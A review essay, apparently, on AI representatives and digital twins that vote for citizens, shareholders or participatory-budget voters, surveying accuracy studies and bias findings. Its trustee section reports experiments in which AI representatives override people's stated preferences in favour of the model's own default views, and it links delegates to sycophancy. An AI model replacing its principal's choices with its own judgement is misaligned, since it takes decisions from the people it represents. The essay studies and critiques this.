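That opinion probably helped a great deal. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading comments from Reddit, and had six newer models predict each person's final view. When the models knew the person's starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean, though those five were still typically off by about 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.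 When they had to guess the starting view from demographic and personality data, all six failed.

### Objections to judging by the result

Under majority voting, Amina's representative does her no harm under the definition, but she would have good reason to complain, because her neighbours now believe that she wanted the street closed. In their later study of AI representatives, Anthis and colleagues asked people separately whether their agent had represented their opinions accurately and whether it had said things they would not say.

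Jarrett and colleagues could answer this objection within their own framework. A situation can include the history of the discussion, so the outcome could include a record of what everyone said. Amina's payoff could then fall when her representative misquotes her. But the more her payoff depends on the exact words, the closer the test comes to copying. Their experiment counted only the revised statement.

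*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that in survey research, if a set of simulated answers matches the answers of a population, shuffling them among the people leaves every total unchanged. Similarly, if the AI representatives of 1,000 voters were shuffled so that each voter had somebody else's, the vote count would be the same, and the gap for every voter would be zero. That may be good enough for someone who wants only the right total, but it is useless to a voter who wants to check what her representative did and correct it.

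The definition also takes people's present preferences as its standard. It allows behaviour to respond to events, so a representative could raise a new objection when its principal would have, but the preferences that determine the payoffs, θ, stay fixed. The resident who opposes a flood wall because she thinks her street is safe might change her mind at a meeting where a neighbour shows her the map. A representative that gets her what she wanted before the meeting would still score well. According to *From Delegates to Trustees*, researchers typically use a similar standard, scoring AI representatives against the preferences people express and so treating the representatives as delegates.

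A more ambitious standard would be to predict what the person would want after taking part, but current models do this badly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested them against a 2017 Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. In simulated panels from six language models, support began between 29% and 89%, and all six panels ended with a majority for halting construction. They ended in similar places even when the agents weren't shown one another's arguments, which means that much of the change had nothing to do with deliberation. Each agent was given only five facts about its person, and the simulated discussion was far more limited than the real one, so richer agents might do better. But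 Pohl and colleagues found a related problem even when the models were given people's starting opinions. The opinions the models simulated changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments a person would find convincing.

### How well interviews and past answers predict one person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most encouraging evidence. Its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than Chinchilla. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then tested how often the model could pick a person's exact answers to 150 questions from the General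 Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld those answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview.

| Method of prediction | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always choosing the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
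| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%, but a representative facing a new proposal would have no such answers to learn from.

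The interviews did not help the model predict choices in the economic games, where people decided how much to share, trust and cooperate. Even with all the personal data, it predicted individual choices no better than guessing the average for everyone. That is a bad sign for representatives that have to bargain, since knowing what people say they value may not reveal what they would give up for others.

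Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, meaning their answers were off by about a quarter of the response scale on average. This was only slightly better than predictions from demographic details alone, which scored 0.746, and even random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people and their twins, which measures how well the twins capture differences between individuals, averaged only 0.20 and was lower still on political questions.

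Most of those tests used GPT-4.1, but the researchers also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found small gains in a long-running Dutch survey, where giving GPT-5.4 a person's background and relevant past answers raised its rate of exact matches from 47.8% to 53.1%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often had low average errors on personality questionnaires while staying close to generic expectations of how people score.

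The studies probably disagree partly because some had models predict answers further from what the researchers had asked people. In the study by Park and colleagues, the interviews directly answered about one scored question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four. Peng and colleagues deliberately used new situations. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested this more directly by interviewing homeowners about windows and doors, then having their digital twins react to unfamiliar advertisements. The twins did better than models given only demographic details, but went wrong on questions far from the interview topics. They also reasoned more deliberately than people, who often reacted on instinct. Adding a person's response to one similar task improved the predictions of ratings. For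 a political representative, this suggests asking the principal about a few comparable proposals, since a longer life story may add little.

Even then, models that are accurate on average can poorly represent the people who differ most from everyone else. Jia and colleagues found little difference in accuracy by gender, age or type of household, but their models were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. A representative matters most for these people, because the most common answer is already a fair guess for everyone else.

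Peng and colleagues suggest a reason. A model starts with a default idea of how people answer, and personal data moves it only part of the way towards the individual. Their twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, work out what this would mean for a group of two. In their model, a representative's expected position is

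λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true preference, μ is the model's default, and λ runs from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more.

Suppose two people are choosing a budget between 0 and 100, the default is 50, and λ is 0.6. If they want 80 and 20, their AI representatives submit 68 and 32. The errors cancel, so the average is still 50. If they want 80 and 70, the representatives submit 68 and 62, and the average is 65 instead of 75.

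Chen and colleagues also let people decide how much to reveal when explaining themselves takes effort. People on opposite sides of the model's default reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from them, while people on the same side are tempted to leave the explaining to each other. So groups whose members agree with one another but disagree with the default are the most exposed to it and have the least incentive to correct it.

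## Digital twins that vote for citizens

The digital twins in the studies above mostly answered surveys. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, wants people to experiment with digital twins that vote on laws. In his 2018 talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he imagined each citizen training a software agent on their reading habits, social media activity or psychological tests. An algorithm chosen from an open marketplace would use this information to predict how the citizen would vote on each bill. The result would be like a senate with as many senators as citizens. People could let their agents vote automatically, approve each vote first, or choose something in between.

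### The case for a personal proxy

Hidalgo's proposal, augmented democracy, is meant partly to solve the problem of bundling, where a vote for a party is a vote for its whole programme. An agent that represents only one citizen could support one party's tax policy and another party's climate policy.

The other problem is that citizens have limited attention. They could avoid bundles by voting on everything themselves, but the US Congress that sat from 2015 to 2017 considered more than 9,000 bills, or over 80 a week. Even much smaller experiments in direct democracy have struggled to hold people's interest. *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo's set of answers to questions about the talk, gives the example of Decide Madrid, which let residents choose how to spend 30 million euros in a single round. Only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean project that put senate bills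 to the public ran for more than a decade and drew only a few thousand votes per bill.

Another solution is liquid democracy, in which people hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on to someone else. Hidalgo objects that a few people would end up deciding for large networks of followers, which is much like having politicians.

Augmented democracy can be adopted gradually. If every agent copied the vote of its district's elected member, the result would be the same as under the present system. Citizens could then let their agents decide anything from one decision in a million to most of them. Hidalgo wants to start with unofficial trials in which each person sees their own agent's predictions, the public sees only totals, and nothing is legally binding.

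Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders restated the proposal in 2025, in an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* that AI Frontiers published. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) describes a very similar design. Schneier and Sanders emphasise that a popular idea can fail at the ballot because its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may have to wait years to try again. Voters can't negotiate over the wording as legislators do, but millions of proxies could. Each proxy would also guess its owner's answers to new questions and check them with her, so that it learns when to ask for help and she learns how far she can rely on it.

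### What citizens might lose

Schneier and Sanders themselves raise one of the main objections, which is that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for a machine to find. Someone who leaves that process to a proxy may come to accept the proxy's account of her views as her own. Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, makes a related point about Doot, a proposal to give every Indian citizen an AI agent. Its supporters expect agents to free people from tiresome negotiation, but Sajjanhar replies that people test claims and come to understand one another by negotiating, disagreeing and compromising.

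Votes that citizens initiate can work as a safety valve when a government stops listening. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI makes these votes easier to organize and more frequent, while weakening the deliberation and civil society around them. He is mainly concerned with campaigners who use AI to draft laws and persuade voters. Proxies would remove another check, because campaigners would no longer need to get a busy public to turn out.

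Hidalgo expects proxies to produce more debate. For example, a newspaper or university could publish how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun laws, and people could argue about the result. Schneier and Sanders add that citizens of any complex society already leave most decisions to institutions they rarely see. Nobody studies 9,000 bills now, so proxies would not cause anyone to stop.

This is a good reply for the many decisions that people now ignore, but a weaker one for the few they argue about, since an agent that votes without consulting its owner would handle those too. Having the agent ask its owner about the issues she cares about most, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would help. The experiments below don't test whether people with proxies would follow politics more or less, because they all simulated votes from existing data.

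### Whether proxy votes should be binding

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, see value in using AI to show a society what its members think, but they oppose making the results binding. In an ordinary vote, people decide for themselves what to put on the ballot, and everyone can see that each ballot counts once. When a language model turns people's words into preferences, they can't follow how it did so, and Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand.

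They also argue that nobody can hold a model to account. It can produce a plausible reason for any choice, but it has no principles to betray and no liability for its mistakes. If people came to believe that the system made the best decisions, they might stop questioning it.

Their main target is a system that works out the will of a whole population. Augmented democracy avoids part of the problem because the agents' votes could be counted as transparently as people's. The opaque step would happen inside each agent, and its owner could compare the agent's vote with her own opinion. This would protect her only if she checked the vote and had time to change it before it took effect.

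Revel and Pénigaud's deeper objection is that people form their preferences partly through the process of deciding. If a citizen has never thought about a bill, there may be no existing preference for her agent to predict. The politicians who now vote on the bill may not have one either, but they have to defend their votes in public, and voters can remove them. Hidalgo's unofficial trials would mostly avoid these objections. Revel and Pénigaud themselves compare a good picture of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find a direction without fixing their route.

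### Unequal data and control by suppliers

A proxy needs information about the person it represents, and much more is available about some people than others. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, warn that models may badly represent groups that produce little of the text used in training, such as remote indigenous communities that are mostly offline. Collecting the same data from everyone may not make proxies equally accurate. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues all answered the same long questionnaires, yet their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

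Schneier and Sanders reply that poorer people already vote less, so equal access to proxies could make participation more equal. Arithmetic partly supports them. On a yes-or-no question, a proxy that votes as its owner would 90% of the time adds an average of 0.9 votes to her side and 0.1 to the other, a net gain of 0.8. A proxy that does so 70% of the time has a net gain of 0.4. Its owner has half the influence of the first owner, but more than if she abstained.

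An accuracy of 70% can be an average of very different figures. If the proxies in a neighbourhood are right 95% of the time for people who agree with the model's default opinion and 45% of the time for people who don't, the second group would do better not to vote at all, because each of their proxies adds, on average, 0.45 votes to their own side and 0.55 to the other.

Some of those defaults come from the model's supplier. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, and more favourable towards government regulation of fees and surcharges. The twins also tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong. That could make a vote better if a proxy should serve its owner's interests, but less representative if it should follow her opinion.

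To limit the power of suppliers, Hidalgo proposes building the system more like email than Facebook. No single company controls email, because many organisations run compatible servers. Citizens would keep their data in personal stores, where competing algorithms would use it. The system would publish estimates of each algorithm's accuracy and bias, and anyone could switch algorithms. He admits that such decentralised systems are hard to update.

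Gudiño and colleagues agree that competition among hundreds of models makes capture less likely, but they don't consider any kind of supplier immune, whether it is a private company, a start-up that depends on investors or, as with the Falcon models, the government of Abu Dhabi. Sajjanhar objects more broadly that giving people proxies doesn't give them control over the identity systems and data standards the proxies rely on. Competition also works best against faults that customers can see. A citizen would probably notice if her agent misrepresented her view on abortion, but not if it leaned slightly towards one side on 50 obscure bills, so the published audits would matter more than the freedom to switch.

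### Predicting Brazilians' choices among 67 policies

Gudiño and colleagues tested whether language models could do the unbundling Hidalgo had in mind. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website saw pairs of policies and picked the one they preferred from each. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. The data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people, about 33 each.

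The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half. The models received a short description of each person, including age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69.4% for Mistral 7B and 69.3% for Falcon 7B. Guessing would be right half the time.

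The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They sorted the choices by the chooser's politics and by which candidate had proposed the chosen policy, which gave four comparisons for each model. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For example, when people on the left chose one of Lula's policies over a policy from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

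This is decent evidence that the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but weaker evidence that they learned about individuals. In this test, the models had no data on a person's own choices, so they would have cast the same votes for any two people with the same description. That is far from Hidalgo's idea of an agent that captures one citizen's unusual mixture of views. The bundle rule is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would always pick whichever policy was more popular among participants in the training half, using no information about the person.

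### Estimating what the whole group wants

The models did more impressive work on totals. Gudiño and colleagues gave each policy a win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it won:

W_i = (times policy i won) / (times policy i appeared in a pair)

The researchers then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 participants. They measured this with R², which is 100% when the two sets of win rates line up perfectly. A random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, reached an R² of roughly 30%. The researchers trained a model on those 13 people and had it predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants. Adding these predictions to the sample raised R² to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, and the method was useful mainly when the sample included less than about 30% of the participants.

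The gains hardly depended on which personal details the models received, which suggests they were mostly learning which policies were popular in general. Estimates improved further when the models also learned from some of each person's own choices, which is closer to what Hidalgo proposed. The population was only the 267 volunteers, who leaned left, so the experiment did not attempt to measure Brazilian opinion.

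All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. This held even after the researchers balanced the training data. The models also sometimes changed their answers when the two policies swapped places, in some cases more than 30% of the time.

The study's six models are now badly outdated. The researchers could not include GPT-4 or Claude 3 because OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet let outsiders fine-tune them. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reprints the study as its first chapter with the same models. The study concluded that language models were not ready for full augmented democracy.

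### From two candidates to 33 projects

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026) tested more complicated ballots in a much larger simulation, with more than 50,000 simulated voters and 363 elections. All of these elections are based on just three US presidential elections, one vote in the Swiss city of Aarau and a survey held before that vote. The researchers reran these with different models, personal details, ballot formats and counting methods.

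The Aarau vote was a participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money. In 2023, 1,703 people chose among 33 projects, with a total budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. The projects included a children's disco, public bicycle pumps and a water playground. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. The researchers simulated the 505 voters who had also described themselves and their priorities in a survey. The survey also asked respondents to vote on five hypothetical projects by choosing one, approving several and scoring each.

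| Vote | Options | Average match between AI and human choices | Chance of guessing a single favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% | 20% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3% |

The match is the share of a person's preferences between pairs of options that the AI's ballot reproduced. The Aarau figures are averages over several ballot formats, so the comparison with chance is only rough. Even so, the models did well when voters chose between two famous candidates and very badly when they chose among 33 local projects. That is a problem for augmented democracy, which appeals mainly because it would let citizens vote on long lists of specific questions.

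The models also made inconsistent choices when the ballot format changed, such as approving one set of projects and then giving their points to another. Their choices were consistent across formats 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people. This comparison overstates the difference, because people in the real vote only distributed points. The researchers derived the simpler ballots from those points, which guaranteed that the human ballots would largely agree.

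Withholding what people had said about the kinds of project they supported reduced the match by 18.1%, while withholding their political interests reduced it by only 3.5%. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal details did slightly better than the language models. Those language models are old, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini.

### How equal shares divides a budget

The overall results matched the real ones much more closely than the individual ballots did, especially under a counting method called equal shares, which Aarau had used for the real vote. This method gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which they can spend only on projects they voted for.

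Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six want three projects that cost 30, 30 and 40. The other four want one project that costs 40. The usual method, which Majumdar and colleagues call utilitarian greedy, funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The three majority projects get six votes each and together cost 100, so the minority gets nothing.

Under equal shares, each voter has 10 to spend. A common version of the method repeatedly picks the affordable project that costs each supporter least. The six each pay 5 for their first 30-cost project and 5 for their second, which leaves them nothing for their third. The four still have 40 between them, which pays for theirs.

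Now suppose two of the four minority voters abstain. The budget of 100 is divided among the eight remaining voters, who get 12.50 each. The two minority voters who still vote have only 25 between them, which is too little to fund their project. AI proxies for the two absent voters could get it funded, but only if they voted as those voters would have.

| Ballots | Share per voter | Money behind the minority's project | Projects funded |
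|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people vote | 10 | 40 | Two at 30 and the minority's at 40 |
| Two of the four abstain | 12.50 | 25 | Two at 30 |
| Accurate proxies replace them | 10 | 40 | Two at 30 and the minority's at 40 |
| Their proxies side with the majority | 10 | 20 | Two at 30 |

In the second and fourth rows, 40 is left over. If the rules give leftover money to the most popular remaining project, it pays for the majority's third choice, and the minority does no better than under the usual method. The minority loses its project in both rows, but the fourth is arguably worse. Organisers could see from low turnout that something was missing, whereas inaccurate proxies leave a record of ten ballots from ten voters and strong support for the majority's projects.

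The example also shows why turnout can matter more under equal shares. Under the usual method, the minority's project loses whether its supporters vote or not.

### Why equal shares tolerates inaccurate ballots

Across the Aarau simulations, AI ballots produced results that matched the real ones by 69.9% on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, a similar proportional method. That was 31.6% higher than under the usual method. This was partly because equal shares funds more projects, but the advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects.

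Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need very little support to win under equal shares, so they tend to keep winning even when the ballots change. In Aarau, 84% of the winners would have stayed the same if 80% of the voters had abstained. The method is therefore robust against bad AI ballots for much the same reason it is robust against missing ones. This helps protect the collective result, but it is little evidence that the proxies vote as citizens would.

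### Standing in for people who might not vote

Majumdar and colleagues then asked whether AI could make up for low turnout. They used 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys both before and after the vote, and picked out those whose answers suggested low digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. They removed some of these people's ballots, recorded how the winning projects changed, and then put AI ballots in their place. Their measure of success was the share of the lost agreement with the full result that the AI ballots recovered:

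Recovery = (agreement with AI ballots − agreement with ballots missing) / (1 − agreement with ballots missing)

If missing ballots reduce the agreement to 80% and AI ballots bring it back up to 90%, the recovery is half.

Using AI to replace likely abstainers recovered more of the lost agreement than using it to replace random voters. The advantage was largest for people with low engagement, reaching up to 50% when AI replaced 94 of the 126 people in that group under equal shares. It was about 40% for people with low digital skills and 25% for people with low trust. Recovery was also somewhat higher under the proportional methods than under the usual one.

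The effect on which projects won was small. When AI ballots replaced likely abstainers, they restored an average of 1.66 projects that had wrongly lost and removed one that had wrongly won. The restored projects tended to rank higher than the removed ones, so some of them were fairly popular. When AI ballots replaced random voters, they were more likely to remove projects that had wrongly won than to restore ones that had wrongly lost.

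Unlike real abstainers, the people in this experiment had voted, so the researchers could check the AI's ballots. They had also filled in two surveys, which gave the AI its information about them. People who ignore the vote will probably ignore the surveys too, so a real proxy would have the least information about the people it is supposed to bring back in. The earlier results suggest that the most important information to have is their opinions about types of project.

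Some abstainers stay away on purpose and may not want a proxy. Majumdar and colleagues exclude them and consider only people who would like to take part but face some barrier. They do not advocate replacing voters with AI, and say that any use of AI proxies should aim to get people voting again so that the proxies are no longer needed.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

Some of the same researchers have since shown where good overall results can hide unfairness. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, predict the votes of 10,912 Americans in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They gave each model a person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics.

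For 2020, Claude was right about 84.8% of individuals, and its estimate of the Democratic share of the vote was off by 3.1 percentage points. But it put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. In all three elections, both models exaggerated the difference between men and women, usually by a factor of two or three. They also overestimated how Republican voters with no more than a high school education were.

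The much smaller Llama model correctly predicted the votes of 85.8% of individuals in 2020, slightly more than Claude. This suggests that accuracy was limited by how much the six facts in each profile could reveal about a person's vote, rather than by the power of the model.

Asking Claude several times and taking the majority answer doesn't correct its mistakes, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. When Qi and colleagues told it only a person's gender, race or education, it assigned every member of a group to the same candidate. A fuller profile weakened these stereotypes but did not remove them.

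Leaving a characteristic out of the profile helped for gender and education but hurt for race, so no simple rule about hiding personal characteristics would have worked for all three. Without gender, Claude's largest error for either gender fell from 10.7 points to 6.2. Without education, its largest error for any education group fell from 10.9 points to 3.9. Individual accuracy barely changed in either case. Without race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly exact to 18.5 points too low.

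Instructions to be fair could also increase errors. Claude's largest error in 2020 was for Native Americans, whom it made look too Democratic by 12.4 points. When the researchers told it not to under-represent the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community, that error rose to 25.8 points, although the sample included only 89 Native Americans. Individual accuracy rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%, so anyone checking only that figure would have thought the instruction had worked.

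## Following a person's opinion or judging their interests

Researchers have mostly judged digital twins by whether they vote as their owners would. If a resident opposes a flood wall because she wrongly believes her street lies above the flood line, a twin that passes this test would vote against the wall and help leave her house unprotected. Long before AI representatives were possible, political theorists argued about whether representatives should ever override the people they represent.

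### Delegates, trustees and better-informed wishes

Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of overriding voters' opinions in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to the British Parliament. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to follow their opinion. This kind of representative is called a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who votes as the voters themselves would. Bristol's voters could at least vote out a trustee they disliked, and by 1780 Burke had lost so much support there that he withdrew from the election.

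James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution, is harder to classify. He hoped that elected representatives would improve on the public's first opinions, but he also warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", a line quoted in *From Delegates to Trustees*, which applies this debate to AI. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took a middle position in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representatives need room to use their own judgement, but should not be persistently at odds with the people they represent, and owe them a good explanation when they disagree.

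People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, face a similar choice. They can train a model to imitate a person's past decisions, which makes it a delegate, or to pursue an estimate of what is good for the person, which makes it a trustee. A delegate can be too obedient. *From Delegates to Trustees* links this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong.

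In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another standard, extrapolated volition, under which an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think. He meant it as a goal for a very powerful AI serving all of humanity, but researchers have since borrowed the idea for agents that represent one person.

Extrapolated volition can differ from a trustee's judgement. Suppose the resident would still oppose the flood wall after seeing the flood map, because she would rather accept the risk than lose her view of the river. An agent that extrapolated her wishes correctly would vote no, but a trustee might vote yes because it judged her house to be worth more than her view.

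Researchers cannot easily tell whether the extrapolation is correct. They can check a delegate's answers against a person's real ones, but nobody has a record of what that person would have thought after a month of study. Deliberative polls are the closest thing to such a record, and models have so far predicted their results badly.

### An experiment with both roles

For *From Delegates to Trustees*, an MIT team led by Suyash Fulay had language models vote in both roles. GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). The team then chose ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage and providing universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree: limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy came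 in two opposing versions, so a model that tended to say yes to everything would contradict itself.

As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

U_yes = α × S_yes + (1 − α) × L_yes

U_no = α × S_no + (1 − α) × L_no

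S is the short-term score, L is the long-term score, and α is the weight on the short term, from 0 to 1. The trustee votes yes if U_yes is higher than U_no.

Suppose the short-term scores are 40 for yes and 60 for no, and the long-term scores are 80 and 50. If α is the short-term weight, U_yes is 80 − 40α and U_no is 50 + 10α. They are equal when α is 0.6, so the vote changes from yes to no above that point. Whoever sets α therefore decides the vote, even though the person and the policy stay the same.

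Maria, one of the imaginary voters, was almost as finely balanced. She is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because she believes in limited government. As her trustee, it scored yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no at 75 and 50. Her vote changes at α = 0.5.

The researchers also tried a version with six scores, one for each of the next six five-year periods. In this version α measures how much each period counts compared with the one before, so a high α now favours the future instead of the present. If yes scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later period, while no scores 60 and then 50, the trustee votes yes only when α is above about 0.71. That means discounting the future by less than about 7% a year, and many people discount it by more.

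### Closer to the experts and closer to the model

The team also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without showing it a biography. These default opinions were mostly liberal on the contested policies. Trustees that gave most of the weight to the long term agreed with the default opinions much more often than delegates did.

| Model | Delegate votes that matched the model's default | Trustee votes that matched it |
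|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On immigration, for example, the delegates supported an increase on behalf of 59% of the voters, averaged across the four models, while the trustees did so for 92%.

On the policies with expert agreement, most of the trustees moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, and seems to have been too weak for the task. As a trustee, it supported raising tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters, but also supported keeping tariffs low on behalf of every voter. Its answers on genetically modified food also depended on the wording, as did Claude Haiku's. The larger models were more consistent. GPT-4o's trustee supported more immigration on behalf of 98% of voters and limiting it on behalf of only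 7%.

Agreement with the model's default changed the most for Republican profiles. On contested policies, their delegates agreed with the default on 19% of votes, and their trustees on almost 62%. So on at least two votes out of five, the trustee voted against the delegate's prediction of what the Republican wanted. Agreement hardly changed for independents, from 78% to 81%, and fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. It also rose a lot for people earning under $50,000, from 54% to 76%, compared with 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

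The same two groups moved furthest towards the experts. Agreement rose from 68% to 87% among Republicans and from 79% to 88% among people on low incomes. Someone who trusts the model would say these voters had the most to gain from a trustee. A Republican voter could reasonably object that the trustee had mostly replaced her political views with the model's.

### Why agreement with experts is an imperfect test

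The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because 39 of the models' 40 default opinions on the consensus policies already matched the expert view. The exception was Claude Sonnet's rejection of a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe.

A trustee might therefore agree with the experts because it reasoned carefully about each person's welfare, or because it ignored the person and fell back on its default. The contested policies are some evidence for the second explanation, since the trustees moved towards the default there too, even without an expert consensus. A better test would use questions on which the model's default is wrong, perhaps because the experts changed their minds after its training ended.

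Experts can also be right to support a policy that is bad for a particular person. Most economists favour free trade, but a steelworker might lose his job when tariffs fall. The trustees had to judge what would benefit each individual, so some variation in their answers across 100 varied people would be a good sign. Instead, GPT-4o's trustee backed universal healthcare, mandatory sex education, eating less meat, a pension for everyone over 65 and housing for the homeless for nearly every voter.

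A more basic problem is what the models counted as a benefit. Some of the instructions defined benefit as a mixture of money, relationships, happiness and career. One imaginary Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o, acting as her trustee, voted to give everyone over 65 a pension because she needed the money. Its scores were so lopsided that no choice of α would have changed the vote. Its reasoning did not mention her belief that people should save for their own retirement. People often vote for what they think is fair to others, but a trustee of this kind would also override a rich voter who wanted higher taxes on herself.

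Since none of these voters exists, the researchers couldn't check whether the delegates were right or whether anyone would have welcomed a trustee. Qi and colleagues found that models exaggerated some political differences between groups of real voters. If the delegates here also made Republicans look too conservative, the true gap between delegate and trustee for Republicans would be smaller than the experiment found. The experiment does show that a small change in a model's instructions can change a large share of its votes, mostly in one political direction.

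In both pairs of models, the larger one had a wider gap between its delegate and trustee votes on contested policies. The gap was 20 points for GPT-4o and about half that for GPT-4o mini. These results gave no sign that bigger models would solve the problem, but four models that are now several generations old are a poor guide to current ones.

These results favour having the agent vote as the person wishes, like a delegate, and offer its judgement of their interests, like a trustee, only as advice. The resident near the river would receive the flood map and an explanation of why she may be mistaken, then decide for herself. This is close to what Pitkin asked of human representatives. It would work only for the few votes that people have time to consider, and most people have never given a proxy any opinion on the rest.

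### Shareholders who don't vote

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and proposals on issues such as climate policy. Many people own shares through mutual funds, and the fund's manager usually votes for them without knowing much about what they want. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each of these investors an AI representative, partly to test whether the idea could work in politics.

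The large fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have tried a simpler solution, letting some investors choose a voting policy from a menu. One policy might emphasise environmental and social goals, and another might follow religious principles. As when voting for a political party, investors have to accept a policy's positions as a bundle. Few people want to even choose a policy, and only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot.

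The economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who also worked on the AI proposal, suggest investor assemblies instead. About 150 randomly chosen investors would meet, hear from experts and write guidelines for the fund's manager, acting somewhat like trustees for the other investors.

Fulay and colleagues give five criteria for choosing between such systems. The table applies them to the three options, broadly following the paper's discussion.

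| Criterion | Menu of policies | Investor assembly | AI representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reflect each investor's particular views? | Only if the menu offers something close | Weakly, since about 150 people stand for millions | Yes, if investors explain their views |
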